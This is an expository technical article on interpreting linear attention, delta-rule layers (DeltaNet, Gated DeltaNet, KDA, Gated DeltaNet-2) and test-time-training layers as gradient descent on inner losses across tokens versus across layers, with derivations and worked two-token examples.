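# Gradient steps across tokens and gradient steps across layers: two optimization readings of linear attention and test-time-training layers

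## Tokens, layers and the matrix that a linear attention layer carries

Linear attention is a way for a neural network to pass information along a sequence, usually a text. A linear attention layer carries a matrix from one word to the next, changes it slightly at every word and computes its output from it. Each change has the form of a step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting a model to data, so the layer seems to train a small model of its own while the network runs. Researchers have also found gradient descent steps from one layer of a network to the next. Both findings are summarized by saying that the network "optimizes something" as it runs, although the steps from word to word and the steps from layer to layer change different things.

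### Representations, keys, values and queries

A language model first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the token's representation, and the layers of the network revise it one after another. A layer does not overwrite what it receives. It computes an update and adds it on, so that if x_t^ℓ stands for the representation at position t after layer ℓ, then

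x_t^ℓ = x_t^{ℓ−1} + (the update from layer ℓ at position t).

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. The network computes a prediction from the final value of this sum. In a language model, the prediction is a set of probabilities for the next token. One complete run from text to prediction is called a forward pass.

Most language models are transformers, in which two kinds of layer alternate. A feedforward layer works on each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions, and for this it computes three vectors from each token's representation x_t, using three trained matrices:

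k_t = W_K x_t,  v_t = W_V x_t,  q_t = W_Q x_t.

The key k_t is the address under which the token's content is stored in memory, the value v_t is that content, and the query q_t is the address from which the token reads. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, borrow an example from earlier work to show how such a memory is useful. A text opens with "Hakuna Matata" and later reaches "Hakuna" again. A model that stored "Matata" under the address "Hakuna" can now complete the phrase, even if the phrase never occurred in its training data. Because the key and value come from the same position, an earlier layer must already have added some information about the preceding word to the representation at "Matata".

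In standard attention the output at position t is a weighted average of values,

o_t = Σ_{i≤t} α_{t,i} v_i,  with α_{t,i} = exp(k_iᵀq_t) / Σ_{j≤t} exp(k_jᵀq_t).

The product k_iᵀq_t measures how well key i matches the query. The softmax, which is the exponential together with the division, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one and gives disproportionately more weight to the highest scores. The sums stop at t because attention in these models is causal, meaning that the output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. Practical versions also rescale the scores and run several such computations, called heads, in parallel, but one head is enough here. The layer compares every new query with every earlier key, so it has to keep all keys and values, and the total work grows with the square of the text's length.

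### Dropping the softmax

Suppose the layer uses the raw scores as weights. The output is then a sum of values, each multiplied by a number, and the query moves outside the sum:

o_t = Σ_{i≤t} v_i (k_iᵀq_t) = (Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_iᵀ) q_t.

Each term v_i k_iᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. The bracket no longer involves the query at all, so the layer can build it up as tokens arrive. Call it S_t. Then

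S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,  o_t = S_t q_t,

starting from S_0 = 0. This is linear attention, and S_t is its state.

The rearrangement does not change the output. A matrix of fixed size can therefore exactly reproduce attention without softmax, even though that form of attention stores a list of keys and values that grows without limit. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a review written partly for neuroscientists, conclude from this that a growing memory is only useful with a retrieval function sharp enough to pick out single items. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S_t holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, regardless of the text's length. Storing the keys and values separately takes 256 numbers per token, which exceeds the size of S_t after 64 tokens.

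Many versions of linear attention first apply a function φ to the keys and queries, and early ones also divided the output by a sum of scores to imitate the softmax. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this division can make the computation numerically unstable, and that recent work omits it and commonly sets φ to the identity, which leaves only the recurrence above.

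What the layer loses becomes visible when it reads with a key that it has already stored. Let all keys have length one, and let the query equal k_j for some earlier position j. Then

S_t k_j = v_j + Σ_{i≤t, i≠j} v_i (k_iᵀk_j).

The first term is the right answer. The second is interference, which is guaranteed to vanish only if every other key is perpendicular to k_j. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so once a text has more than d tokens, some keys must overlap. The additive rule also cannot remove anything from the state. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) call interference the central failure that newer variants of the layer try to repair, mainly with the delta rule, which writes only the part of a value that the state does not already predict.

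Suppose the first token has key k_1 = (1, 0) and value v_1 = 1, and the second has key k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and value v_2 = 0. Both keys have length one, and their inner product is k_1ᵀk_2 = 0.6, so what the layer writes under one key affects what it reads under the other. Because the values are single numbers, the state is a row of two numbers. The keys are linearly independent, so there is a row that returns exactly 1 for the first key and 0 for the second. Whether the layer reaches that row after processing each pair once depends on its update rule.

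### Gradient descent on a squared error

To say that a layer "arrives at" a good state is to treat the state as a model with something to fit. The state should satisfy S k_i ≈ v_i for the stored pairs, and a natural measure of failure, or loss, is the squared error

L(S) = ½ Σ_i ‖S k_i − v_i‖².

Gradient descent lowers a loss L(S) by repeatedly making small corrections to S. The gradient ∇L(S) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the opposite way, replacing S with S − η∇L(S), where η is the step size. For example, suppose a model with one weight w predicts 2w for the input 2, and the target is 6. The loss is ½(2w − 6)², and its gradient at w = 0 is −12. From there, a step size of 0.1 moves w to 1.2 and the prediction to 2.4. A step size of 0.25 moves w to 3, which gives the target exactly. A step size of 0.6 overshoots to a prediction of 14.4, which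 is further from the target than the initial prediction of 0.

A full-batch step uses the gradient of the whole sum over all pairs. An online step uses the gradient for a single pair, usually the newest. Online steps take little compute and don't require storing old pairs, but their result depends on the order of the data, and correcting the fit to the newest pair can worsen the fit to an earlier one. This can happen in the example above because the keys overlap.

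### Two kinds of weights, two losses

S_t is a matrix that turns queries into outputs, as a layer of weights in a neural network does. The matrices W_K, W_V and W_Q are called slow weights because they stay fixed after training. S_t starts afresh with every text and changes at every token, so researchers call its entries fast weights. Irie and Gershman describe two networks, a slow one that "programs" a fast one by producing the keys and values that determine the fast one's changes.

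Each kind of weight has its own loss. The outer loss is the training loss, usually the error in predicting the next token, and gradient descent on it sets the slow weights over many texts. The inner loss measures how badly the state maps keys to values, and it applies to the fast weights within one text. Irie and Gershman pair each of ten update rules from this family with an inner loss that the rule descends. For such a rule, the inner loss is a way to describe the update, and the program that runs the layer contains the formula for S_t and need not compute any loss. Standard training differentiates the outer loss through the whole chain of state updates, so it favors keys and values that help predict the next token, whether or not they also lower the inner loss.

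### Where the pieces came from

Two update rules used in these layers are much older than the transformer. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a rule that corrects a linear model after each example, using the model's error on that example. Signal-processing engineers know it as the least mean squares algorithm, and Yang and colleagues identify it with the delta rule in today's layers. Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory of 1972 stores a key-value pair by adding an outer product to a matrix, and retrieves a value by multiplying the matrix with a query. This is the linear attention recurrence without a network to choose the keys and values.

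During the 1980s, several researchers proposed adding fast-changing connections to slow-changing ones, but according to Irie and Gershman, none of them had a way to learn how the fast connections should change. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, for instance, trained both sets of weights in 1987 by the same gradient descent with two different learning rates. In 1991 and 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a slow network that learns by gradient descent to generate the weight changes of a fast one. Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues arrived at the same recurrence in 2020 with their linear transformer, while looking for a substitute for softmax attention that needed less computation. Imanol Schlag and colleagues made the equivalence to Schmidhuber's fast weights explicit in 2021. They also replaced the additive write with the delta rule and named the resulting model DeltaNet. Their training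 algorithm had to process text one token at a time, which uses modern hardware inefficiently. Yang and colleagues removed the need for this in 2024 and trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

Large released models now use descendants of this layer. Qwen's August 2026 model card for Qwen3.8-27B lists 48 of its 64 layers as Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule layer whose state also decays. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, as a related delta-rule layer. The remaining layers in both models attend to individual earlier tokens, which a fixed-size state cannot keep as separate entries.

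### A grid with two sides

All of this computation can be laid out on a grid, with the tokens of a text from left to right (the token axis) and the layers of the network from bottom to top (the depth axis). The cell for token t and layer ℓ holds the representation x_t^ℓ. The state of a linear attention layer is carried rightward along one row and changes at each token, while the residual stream runs up a single column and changes at each layer.

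Engineers already treat tokens and layers separately. Kimi (2026), announcing Kimi K3, the model from which K3.1 Pro derives, presented two architectural changes as improving the flow of information, one across sequence length and the other across model depth. The first is the use of delta-rule layers. The second lets the model retrieve representations selectively from earlier layers instead of adding them all up uniformly, as an ordinary residual stream would. The claims about optimization divide the same way, although these architectural claims are not about optimization.

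The claim that a forward pass optimizes something can mean that the state in some row improves from token to token, as a model does under online training. It can also mean that the representation in a column improves from layer to layer, with each layer acting as one iteration of an algorithm. The two readings differ in the number of steps. On a text of 1,000 tokens, each of the 48 delta-rule layers in Qwen3.8-27B updates its state 1,000 times, and doubling the text doubles the updates. The number of layers is 64 whatever the length of the text. Evidence for one reading is not by itself evidence for the other, because a test of the first has to follow S from t − 1 to t inside one layer, while a test of the second has to hold the position fixed and follow the representation from ℓ − 1 to ℓ.

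## One gradient step per token: linear attention and the delta rule

Each time a new key and value arrive, a layer adds an update to its state S. Describing this update as a gradient step requires a loss for the token and a step size. Linear attention and the delta rule can both be described this way, and their losses differ by a single term, apart from a constant.

### Two losses and their gradients

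For linear attention the loss at token t is a correlation loss, the negative inner product of the value with the state's response to the key:

ℓ_t(S) = −v_tᵀ S k_t = −Σ_{a,b} v_{t,a} S_{ab} k_{t,b}.

It is low when the response S k_t is large and points the same way as v_t. The entry S_{ab} appears in only one term of the sum, so the derivative with respect to it is −v_{t,a} k_{t,b}, and all these derivatives together form the matrix −v_t k_tᵀ. A step of size 1 subtracts that matrix from the old state:

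S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ.

This is the linear attention recurrence. The gradient does not depend on S, so the layer writes the same update whatever the state already holds. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuitive reason why linear transformers do worse than DeltaNet at retrieving information from the text.

The delta rule comes from the squared error on the newest pair,

ℓ_t(S) = ½‖S k_t − v_t‖².

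Let r = S k_t − v_t be the error. Changing S_{ab} moves only the component r_a, by k_{t,b} per unit of change, so the derivative is r_a k_{t,b} and the gradient is r k_tᵀ. A step of size β_t from S_{t−1} gives

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ.

The write rate is therefore the step size. The layer computes it from the token, usually through a sigmoid (a function with outputs between 0 and 1), so each token sets the size of its own step. Multiplying the update by k_t shows its effect on the pair that caused it:

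v_t − S_t k_t = (1 − β_t‖k_t‖²)(v_t − S_{t−1} k_t).

*One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026) derives the stability condition from this identity. The error on the current pair shrinks whenever β_t‖k_t‖² lies strictly between 0 and 2. For keys of length one, β_t = 0 leaves the state unchanged, β_t = 1 removes the error, and values between 1 and 2 overshoot, so the error changes sign. A rate of 1.5 fits the current pair as well as a rate of 0.5, so the inner loss gives no reason to allow rates above 1. Irie and Gershman note that DeltaNet implementations typically allow rates up to 2 anyway, because the sign change lets the recurrence carry out computations that it otherwise could not.

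### A loss without a minimum

Expanding the squared error exposes the term that separates the two rules:

½‖S k_t − v_t‖² = ½‖S k_t‖² − v_tᵀ S k_t + ½‖v_t‖².

The last term is constant and the middle one is the correlation loss. Linear attention lacks the first term, ½‖S k_t‖², which penalizes a large response. If S = c v_t k_tᵀ for some number c, the correlation loss is −c‖v_t‖²‖k_t‖², which decreases without bound as c grows, so no state minimizes it. Lei, Zhang and Poria (2025), in *Exact Flow Linear Attention*, connect this unbounded objective to a memory that may grow without limit over a long context.

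The growth rate depends on the keys. If the same key-value pair appears n times and the key has length one, linear attention returns n times the value, whereas the delta rule with β = 1 stores the value once and then writes nothing because the error is zero. Contributions from pairs in unrelated directions partly cancel. If keys and values are independent random vectors of length one in d dimensions, the squared overlap of two keys averages 1/d, and the interference from t tokens has a typical size of √(t/d). With d = 128, the interference after 12,800 tokens is typically ten times the size of a stored value. Trained keys are not random, and if they share a common direction, the growth can be closer to proportional to t.

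Wang and colleagues make the comparison with an exact least-squares fit. They bound the length of its output by

‖q_t‖ Σ_i ‖v_i‖‖k_i‖ / λ_min,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ and measures how well the keys cover the direction they cover worst. Numerator and denominator both tend to grow with the text. Linear attention in effect drops the denominator, which Wang and colleagues connect to its instability in training. They also explain in this way why normalizing the output helps: it roughly restores the missing division.

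A quadratic term bounds the loss from below, but the resulting loss may not match how the layer reads its state. Irie and Gershman list a layer called OjaNet, named after Oja's rule for finding principal components, with the loss −v_tᵀ S k_t + ½‖Sᵀv_t‖². Completing the square turns this into ½‖Sᵀv_t − k_t‖² plus a constant. Minimizing this loss trains Sᵀ to map values to keys, but the layer reads by multiplying S with a query. Irie and Gershman report that OjaNet did worse than DeltaNet on some sequence tasks.

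### Forgetting as weight decay

Many layers keep the additive write and shrink the old state first:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,

with a forget gate α_t between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the softmax weights α_{t,i}). The loss that Irie and Gershman pair with this rule is

ℓ_t(S) = −v_tᵀ S k_t + ((1 − α_t)/2)‖S‖²,

where ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Its gradient is −v_t k_tᵀ + (1 − α_t)S, so a step of size 1 removes the fraction 1 − α_t of the old state and adds the new outer product. Engineers know the same operation from ordinary training as weight decay, where it keeps slow weights small. Here it acts on fast weights, and the token sets its strength. The penalty also gives the loss a minimum, at v_t k_tᵀ/(1 − α_t). If α stays at 0.99, the state can never exceed a hundred times the largest single write. If the gate reaches 1, penalty and bound both disappear.

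Decay shrinks every association equally, including those that nothing has contradicted. The delta rule changes the response only along the current key. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) combines the two in Gated DeltaNet:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ.

This too is one step of size β_t on a single loss, which Irie and Gershman write as

(1/(2α_t))‖v_t − α_t S k_t‖² + ((1 − α_t)/(2β_t))‖S‖².

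The coefficients look contrived, but differentiating the loss shows that each cancels a factor that would otherwise keep the gradient step from matching the rule. Irie and Gershman also give an alternative that measures the error before the decay, with the simpler first term ½‖v_t − S k_t‖². But with β_t = 1 and a key of length one, that version returns v_t − (1 − α_t)S_{t−1}k_t for the key k_t, whereas Gated DeltaNet returns v_t exactly.

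### The same state as a single full-batch step

Now take the squared error over all pairs so far, L_t(S) = ½ Σ_{i≤t} ‖S k_i − v_i‖². Its gradient is Σ_i (S k_i − v_i)k_iᵀ, which at S = 0 reduces to −Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ. One full-batch step of size 1 from zero therefore lands on

S = Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_iᵀ,

and this is the linear attention state at token t. Wang and colleagues use this derivation to place linear attention among regression methods. The matrix that t online steps on the correlation loss produce is also the result of one full-batch step on the squared error. There is a plain reason: the losses differ by ½‖S k_i‖², whose gradient S k_i k_iᵀ vanishes at S = 0.

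Under the full-batch description, no learning carries over from one token to the next. At position t, the layer takes one gradient step from zero on a loss over t pairs. At position t + 1, it starts from zero again, on a loss with one more pair. The running sum is only an efficient way to compute each gradient. A linear attention layer therefore fits "one step per token" and "one step per layer" equally well, and we can't tell from its state which description is better.

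A second step would settle it. From the state S⁽¹⁾ = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ, another full-batch step of size η gives

S⁽²⁾ = S⁽¹⁾ − η Σ_i (S⁽¹⁾k_i − v_i) k_iᵀ = S⁽¹⁾(I − η Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ) + η Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ.

The gradient of the extra term is no longer zero, so the update now depends on the errors. A second pass with the correlation loss would just double S⁽¹⁾. The squared-error step needs either the matrix Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ, which linear attention does not store, or another pass over all the pairs, which a further layer could provide. The delta rule instead measures the error on pair t using a state built from the t − 1 earlier pairs, corrects that error, and does not revisit the pair.

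### Two tokens, worked through

The example from the introduction has keys k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8), with values 1 and 0. Linear attention starts from a state of zero and adds 1·(1, 0), then 0·(0.6, 0.8), so its final state is (1, 0). Reading this state at the first key gives the correct value of 1, but reading it at the second gives 0.6 instead of 0. The error is interference from the first write, and the second token doesn't remove it because its value of zero makes its update zero.

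With β = 1, the delta rule also reaches (1, 0) after the first token. At the second token it predicts 0.6 where the value is 0, so the error is −0.6 and the layer adds −0.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48). The state ends at (0.64, −0.48). This gives the correct reading at the second key, 0.64·0.6 − 0.48·0.8 = 0, but a reading of 0.64 instead of 1 at the first. The interference has moved to the first key, where the second write changes the reading by −0.6 times the overlap of 0.6, or −0.36. The delta rule has a lower loss L_2 than linear attention, 0.065 against 0.18, but it too misses the row that fits both pairs, (1, −0.75). Repeating the two pairs many times would bring the state to that row, but a text usually presents each pair only once.

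The order of the pairs also matters. If the pair with value 0 comes first, the delta rule writes nothing for it, then writes (1, 0) for the other pair, and ends in the same state as linear attention. In both orders, the delta rule's reading is correct at the newest key but wrong at the older one.

In this example, a second full-batch step of size 1 from (1, 0) happens to land on (0.64, −0.48), the same point as the delta rule, because the first pair has no error left and linear attention wrote nothing for the second. If v_2 is changed to 1, the three procedures give different results. Linear attention ends at (1.6, 0.8), a second full-batch step moves that to (0.64, 0.32), and the delta rule ends at (1.24, 0.32).

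Trained layers overwrite in the same way. Song and Chen measured this in a 340-million-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a variant of Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay factor for each key coordinate. They picked 16 positions in each of 32 validation texts, fixed the pair stored at each position, and compared the error on that pair just before and just after the next token's write. The next write lowered the error in 51.2% of cases in layer 9. In layer 18, the last, it lowered the error in 30.5% of cases and often raised it.

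### Three choices in a regression layer

Wang and colleagues treat all these layers as answers to one problem. A layer first memorizes, by looking for a function m that roughly minimizes

½ Σ_{i≤t} γ_i ‖v_i − m(k_i)‖²,

and then retrieves, by outputting m(q_t). They call this test-time regression, because the layer fits m anew on every text. A designer chooses the weights γ_i on past pairs, the class of functions that m may come from, and the solver, meaning the procedure that does the minimizing.

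| Layer | Weights on past pairs | Function class | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear maps | One full-batch gradient step from S = 0 |
| Linear attention with a forget gate | Falling with age | Linear maps | One full-batch gradient step from S = 0 |
| DeltaNet | Equal | Linear maps | One online gradient step per token from S_{t−1} |

Other methods in the same scheme use nonlinear functions or solve the problem exactly. The scheme also includes softmax attention, as a regression that averages stored values near the query without fitting a matrix.

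In this scheme, the forget gate, which looks like a penalty on the state in a single token's update, can also be read as a discount on older tokens across the whole text. Unrolling the gated recurrence gives S_t = Σ_i γ_i v_i k_iᵀ with γ_i = α_{i+1}α_{i+2}⋯α_t, which is one full-batch gradient step from zero on the loss with token i weighted by γ_i.

The choices are less independent than they appear in the table. DeltaNet's objective weights all pairs equally, but its solver favors recent ones, as the example showed. "Roughly minimizes" also includes crude approximations. The exact linear solution with equal weights is (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ)(Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ)⁻¹, and linear attention treats the second matrix as the identity. According to Wang and colleagues, this gives an optimal memory only while the keys are perpendicular, have length one, and are no more numerous than their dimensions. Tumma, Loo and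 Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, describe linear attention as an offline approximation to the same solution and DeltaNet as an online one, and prove that an exact correction for the overlap among keys makes the two coincide. The framework is therefore useful for identifying what two layers have in common and where they differ, but much less so for judging how well a layer fits its pairs, since a solver may stop after one crude step.

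### One update, several procedures

Reasoning backward, from an update to the optimization behind it, is harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, started from an objective and derived a layer. Their new state minimizes

‖S − S_{t−1}‖² + β_t‖S k_t − v_t‖²,

which trades closeness to the old state against fit to the new pair. (Longhorn has a separate β for each value coordinate; one is enough here.) Setting the gradient to zero gives

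S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_t k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ.

This resembles the delta rule, except that the error on the right belongs to the new state. Numerical analysts call such a step implicit. Multiplying by k_t and solving shows that the new error is the old one divided by 1 + β_t‖k_t‖², and substituting this back gives

S_t = S_{t−1} + [β_t/(1 + β_t‖k_t‖²)] (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ.

The result is the delta rule with a different write rate. Lei and colleagues reach the same form by letting the state flow continuously down the squared error for a time β_t, instead of taking one straight step, which gives the rate (1 − e^{−β_t‖k_t‖²})/‖k_t‖². The three updates differ when β is large. With a key of length one and β = 3, the ordinary step doubles the error and reverses its sign, the implicit step leaves a quarter of it, and the continuous flow leaves 5%.

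We can't tell from the update alone which procedure produced it, because the procedures differ only in the number that multiplies the error. For a key of length one, an effective rate of 0.5 could come from an ordinary gradient step with β = 0.5, an implicit step with β = 1 or a continuous flow with β ≈ 0.69. We also can't tell which objective was used. Liu and colleagues minimize a sum of two terms, but one gradient step on the error term alone gives the same update at the same effective rate.

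The layer people train can also differ from the layer they derived. The matrix I − εk_t k_tᵀ, with ε the rate above, is awkward to compute in parallel along a text, so the Longhorn that Liu and colleagues built keeps only its diagonal. Each entry then changes by ε(v_{t,a} − S_{ab}k_{t,b})k_{t,b}. This is still a gradient step on a squared error, but the error compares v_{t,a} with each product S_{ab}k_{t,b} separately, while the output uses their sum. For the state (1, 0) and the second token of the example, with ε = 0.5, the derived update cuts the error at that key from 0.6 to 0.3, and the diagonal update cuts it only to 0.49. Liu and colleagues report 1.8 times the sample efficiency of Mamba, a recurrent model with learned decay, at 1.3 billion parameters. They measured this with the diagonal version, so it is doubtful how much of the gain comes from the original objective.

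### When erasing and writing part ways

In the delta rule the key does two jobs. The layer reads the old response along k_t and writes the correction along k_t, and a single β_t governs both. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, separate them with an erase gate b_t, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each key coordinate, and a write gate w_t, which has one for each value coordinate. With ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate,

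e_t = b_t ⊙ k_t,  z_t = w_t ⊙ v_t,  S_t = S̄_t + (z_t − S̄_t e_t) k_tᵀ,

where S̄_t is the old state after a decay with one factor per key coordinate, as in KDA. If all the entries of both gates equal the same β_t, the layer is KDA; if the decay factors are also equal, it is Gated DeltaNet.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues give a local objective for this rule, in their notation the sum of ‖S − S̄_t‖² and a term linear in S that contains the old error z_t − S̄_t e_t as a constant. Their update minimizes this objective, but every update minimizes an objective of this kind. For any Δ, S̄_t + Δ minimizes ‖S − S̄_t‖² − 2⟨S, Δ⟩, where ⟨S, Δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Because this objective is built from the update itself, its existence doesn't distinguish gradient rules from other rules. The test should be whether a single function of S, fixed by the token's keys, values and gates,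 has a gradient that gives the right step from every possible state.

Calculus provides such a test through the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each component of the step with respect to each entry of the state. If the step is the gradient of a smooth function, the Jacobian is symmetric, because the order of two differentiations does not matter. *Curl Descent* (2025) uses this symmetry to show that learning rules which mix two opposite kinds of plasticity are in general not gradient descent. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric and the variables range over a whole space without gaps, the step is the gradient of some function. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) notes this for parameters in general, and it applies to S because its entries range over such a space.

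Leave the decay aside for a moment and drop the token index. The step goes against the field

U(S) = (S e − z) kᵀ.

Its (a, b) entry changes with S_{ad} at the rate e_d k_b, and its (a, d) entry changes with S_{ab} at the rate e_b k_d. Symmetry requires e_d k_b = e_b k_d for all b and d, which holds only if e is a multiple of k. The erase gate must therefore have the same value c wherever the key is nonzero. The function is then (c/2)‖S k‖² − zᵀS k. At c = 0 this is a correlation loss, and at any positive c it is a squared error with target z/c, up to a constant. The write gate does not affect the test, whatever its values, because it only changes the target.

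If k = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0.5, 1), then e = (0.3, 0.8). The two rates are 0.48 and 0.24. Because they differ, no scalar loss has this step as its gradient.

Including the decay makes the condition stricter. The whole move from S_{t−1} to S_t is one gradient step only if e_t multiplied by the decay factors is parallel to k_t. Gated DeltaNet meets this condition, consistent with the combined loss above. KDA generally does not, because its decay factors differ between coordinates. Its update is instead two gradient steps, first on a weighted penalty for the size of the state and then, from the resulting state, on the squared error.

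A weaker statement still holds for Gated DeltaNet-2. Song and Chen observe that its write is a preconditioned gradient step when the erase gates are positive, which a sigmoid ensures. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix, here on the key side, to stretch or shrink the step in some directions. The loss ½‖S e − z‖² has the gradient (S e − z)eᵀ, and dividing each column by the matching erase gate turns eᵀ into kᵀ. Tumma and colleagues deliberately use the same structure in their preconditioned DeltaNet, where the layer reads with the key and writes along a second vector computed from the key and a summary of earlier keys.

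Calling the step preconditioned claims little more than that it lowers the error on the pair (e, z) if it is not too large. For any two vectors e and k with a positive inner product, some symmetric, positive-definite matrix takes e to k. (Positive-definite means, roughly, that the matrix never turns a vector by 90 degrees or more.) So a preconditioner exists for every step that points downhill on the gated loss, even if the erase gate is zero on some coordinates, as long as the others keep the inner product positive. The step in Gated DeltaNet-2 is not too large, because it multiplies the error by 1 − eᵀk, which lies between 0 and 1 for a key of length one.

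But (e, z) is not the pair (k, v), so a step that improves the fit in the preconditioned sense can worsen it in the plain sense. Suppose the state and the key are both (0.6, 0.8) and the value is 1. The state already returns the correct value for this key. With the erase gate (0.5, 1) and a fully open write gate, the layer reads 0.82 along e and writes the remaining 0.18 as a correction. The error on the gated pair falls from 0.18 to 0.03, but the response to the actual key rises from 1 to 1.18.

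The evidence is mixed on whether giving up an exact inner loss hurts Gated DeltaNet-2 in practice. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found Gated DeltaNet-2 the strongest overall, ahead of Gated DeltaNet and KDA, with the clearest gains on retrieval from long texts. In Song and Chen's smaller comparison, with 340 million parameters and 15 billion tokens, KDA did better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 27.4 on WikiText-2 against 29.6 for Gated DeltaNet-2. The next write also helped an earlier pair less often in Gated DeltaNet-2 than in KDA in layer 9 (38.7% of cases) and layer 18 (26.2%), but more often in layer 1.

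### The state as a sum of write errors

One way of writing the delta rule needs no loss. Define

u_t = β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t),

the error at token t scaled by the write rate. The update is then S_t = S_{t−1} + u_t k_tᵀ, and from S_0 = 0 it adds up to

S_t = Σ_{i≤t} u_i k_iᵀ,  o_t = Σ_{i≤t} u_i (k_iᵀ q_t).

Yang and colleagues describe this as linear attention with "pseudo" values u_i in place of the v_i. They use it to train DeltaNet without storing a full matrix for every token.

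In the example, u_1 is 1 and u_2 is −0.6. After both writes, the state outputs 1 − 0.6·0.6 = 0.64 at the first key and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 at the second. The second token has the value 0 but still writes −0.6, because the state had predicted 0.6. A token whose value the state already predicts writes nothing, however large the value is.

Expanding the recurrence in the original values gives a less convenient picture, in which every later key reshapes every earlier contribution:

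S_t = Σ_i β_i v_i k_iᵀ (I − β_{i+1}k_{i+1}k_{i+1}ᵀ)⋯(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ).

In the write-error form a contribution never changes once the layer has made it, and later tokens correct it only by adding contributions of their own. This makes it possible to trace an output back to single writes. The dependence on the past has moved into the u_i, since

u_t = β_t (v_t − Σ_{i<t} u_i (k_iᵀk_t)),

a triangular system of equations in which each write depends only on earlier ones.

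This form still holds after the changes that meant the gradient description no longer applied. In Gated DeltaNet-2, the write is u_i = z_i − S̄_i e_i, and the state is still a sum of terms u_i k_iᵀ, each shrunk by the decay since token i.

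## Stronger learners inside the layer: test-time training and exact regression

The delta rule trains a linear model with one gradient step per pair. Researchers have tried to improve on this by replacing the linear model with a small neural network, or by replacing the single step with an exact fit to every pair so far.

### A small network as the state

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, let the state be the weights of any model f that turns one vector into another. They call the result a test-time-training (TTT) layer, because f goes on learning from each new text after the training of the network has ended. With S for the weights of f, the inner loss at token t is, up to a constant factor,

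ℓ_t(S) = ½‖f(k_t; S) − v_t‖².

The layer takes a gradient step on this loss and then outputs f(q_t; S_t). If f is just a matrix, the layer is DeltaNet.

Sun and colleagues started from self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by restoring data from a damaged copy. In their account, outer training determines how x_t is damaged, and therefore which task the state learns. One trained projection of x_t supplies the input to f (the training view), a second supplies the target (the label view), and a third supplies the input from which the layer computes its output (the test view). These views are the key, value and query, respectively.

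As with the delta rule, outer training must differentiate through the inner steps. This is easy for a matrix state, whose inner gradient is a short formula. For a network, the inner gradient comes from a backward pass through f, so training must differentiate that pass too. Outer training also learns the starting state S_0 and a vector that the layer uses to compute the step size at each token.

Sun and colleagues built two versions, TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP. TTT-Linear uses f(x) = x + LN(Sx), where LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. TTT-Linear is close to DeltaNet but not identical, because of the normalization. TTT-MLP replaces Sx with a two-layer network whose hidden layer is four times as wide as its input. For 64-dimensional keys, this increases the state from 4,096 weights to about 32,768.

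The models had up to 1.3 billion parameters. On texts of 32,000 tokens, TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP kept getting better at predicting later tokens, while Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000. With equal training compute, TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear on short texts and better on long ones, as one would expect if the extra capacity helps only when there is a lot to store. In the first three TTT layers of a small model, each step on average lowered the inner loss on its own token, and the advantage over the untrained starting state grew along the text.

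### Mini-batches of tokens

An inner step at token t needs the state from token t − 1, so the layer would have to process a text one token at a time. For a matrix and the delta rule, algebra provides a way around this, but not for a general network. Sun and colleagues instead compute the gradients at a slightly outdated state. They divide the text into mini-batches of B tokens and use

S_t = S_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ_t(S_{t′}),

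where t′ is the last token of the previous mini-batch. The state still changes at every token, but all B gradients start from the same S_{t′}, so the hardware can compute them at the same time.

With a mini-batch size of B = 1, this is the online rule. If B covers the whole text and f is a matrix that starts at zero, every gradient is evaluated at zero and the layer is linear attention. Intermediate values of B therefore give layers between linear attention and the delta rule.

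The mini-batch size B strongly affects perplexity. Sun and colleagues started from linear attention in a model with 125 million parameters and added the parts of TTT-Linear one by one, which lowered perplexity from 15.23 to 11.09. The largest single improvement, from 14.05 to 12.35, came from reducing B from 2,048 to 16. Smaller values of B lowered perplexity further, but 16 was a compromise between perplexity and speed.

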